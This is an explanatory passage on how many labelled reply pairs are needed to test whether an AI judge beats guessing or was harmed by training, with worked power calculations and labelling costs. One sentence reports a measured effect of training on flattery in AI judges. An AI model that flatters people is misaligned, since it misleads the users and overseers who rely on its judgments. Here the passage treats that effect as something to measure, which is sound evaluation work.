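Small tests can't detect small differences. Suppose a judge picks the reply with the better tone in 55 per cent of pairs, and the developer wants to know whether that is better than guessing. The usual formula for the number of pairs is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the judge's true success rate. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55,

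n = (0.980 + 0.419)² / 0.0025 = 783

194 pairs are enough to distinguish a judge from guessing if it is right 60 per cent of the time, and 47 are enough if it is right 70 per cent of the time. With 100 pairs, a judge that guesses will score 55 per cent or more nearly one time in five.

The two orders of a pair count as one observation because the second verdict depends heavily on the first. Ties add no information about which reply the judge prefers, so if a third of pairs are tied, the developer needs about 1,175 pairs to get 783 decisions.

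Finding out whether training has harmed a judge takes similar numbers. When the seed model and the trained judge see the same pairs, only the verdicts that changed show whether training helped or hurt. If training changes one verdict in five, and 60 per cent of the changes are for the worse, accuracy drops by four points. Detecting that drop takes 194 changed verdicts, or about 970 pairs. The effect of training on flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured was of this size, but they had only 100 questions.

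If three people label each of 783 pairs at $1.30 per label, testing one quality costs about $3,000, far less than the half a million dollars Lambert quotes for a contract to collect training preferences. The test pairs have to stay out of training, and a developer who uses 256 labels to refit a judge's weights needs new labels to test the new weights.
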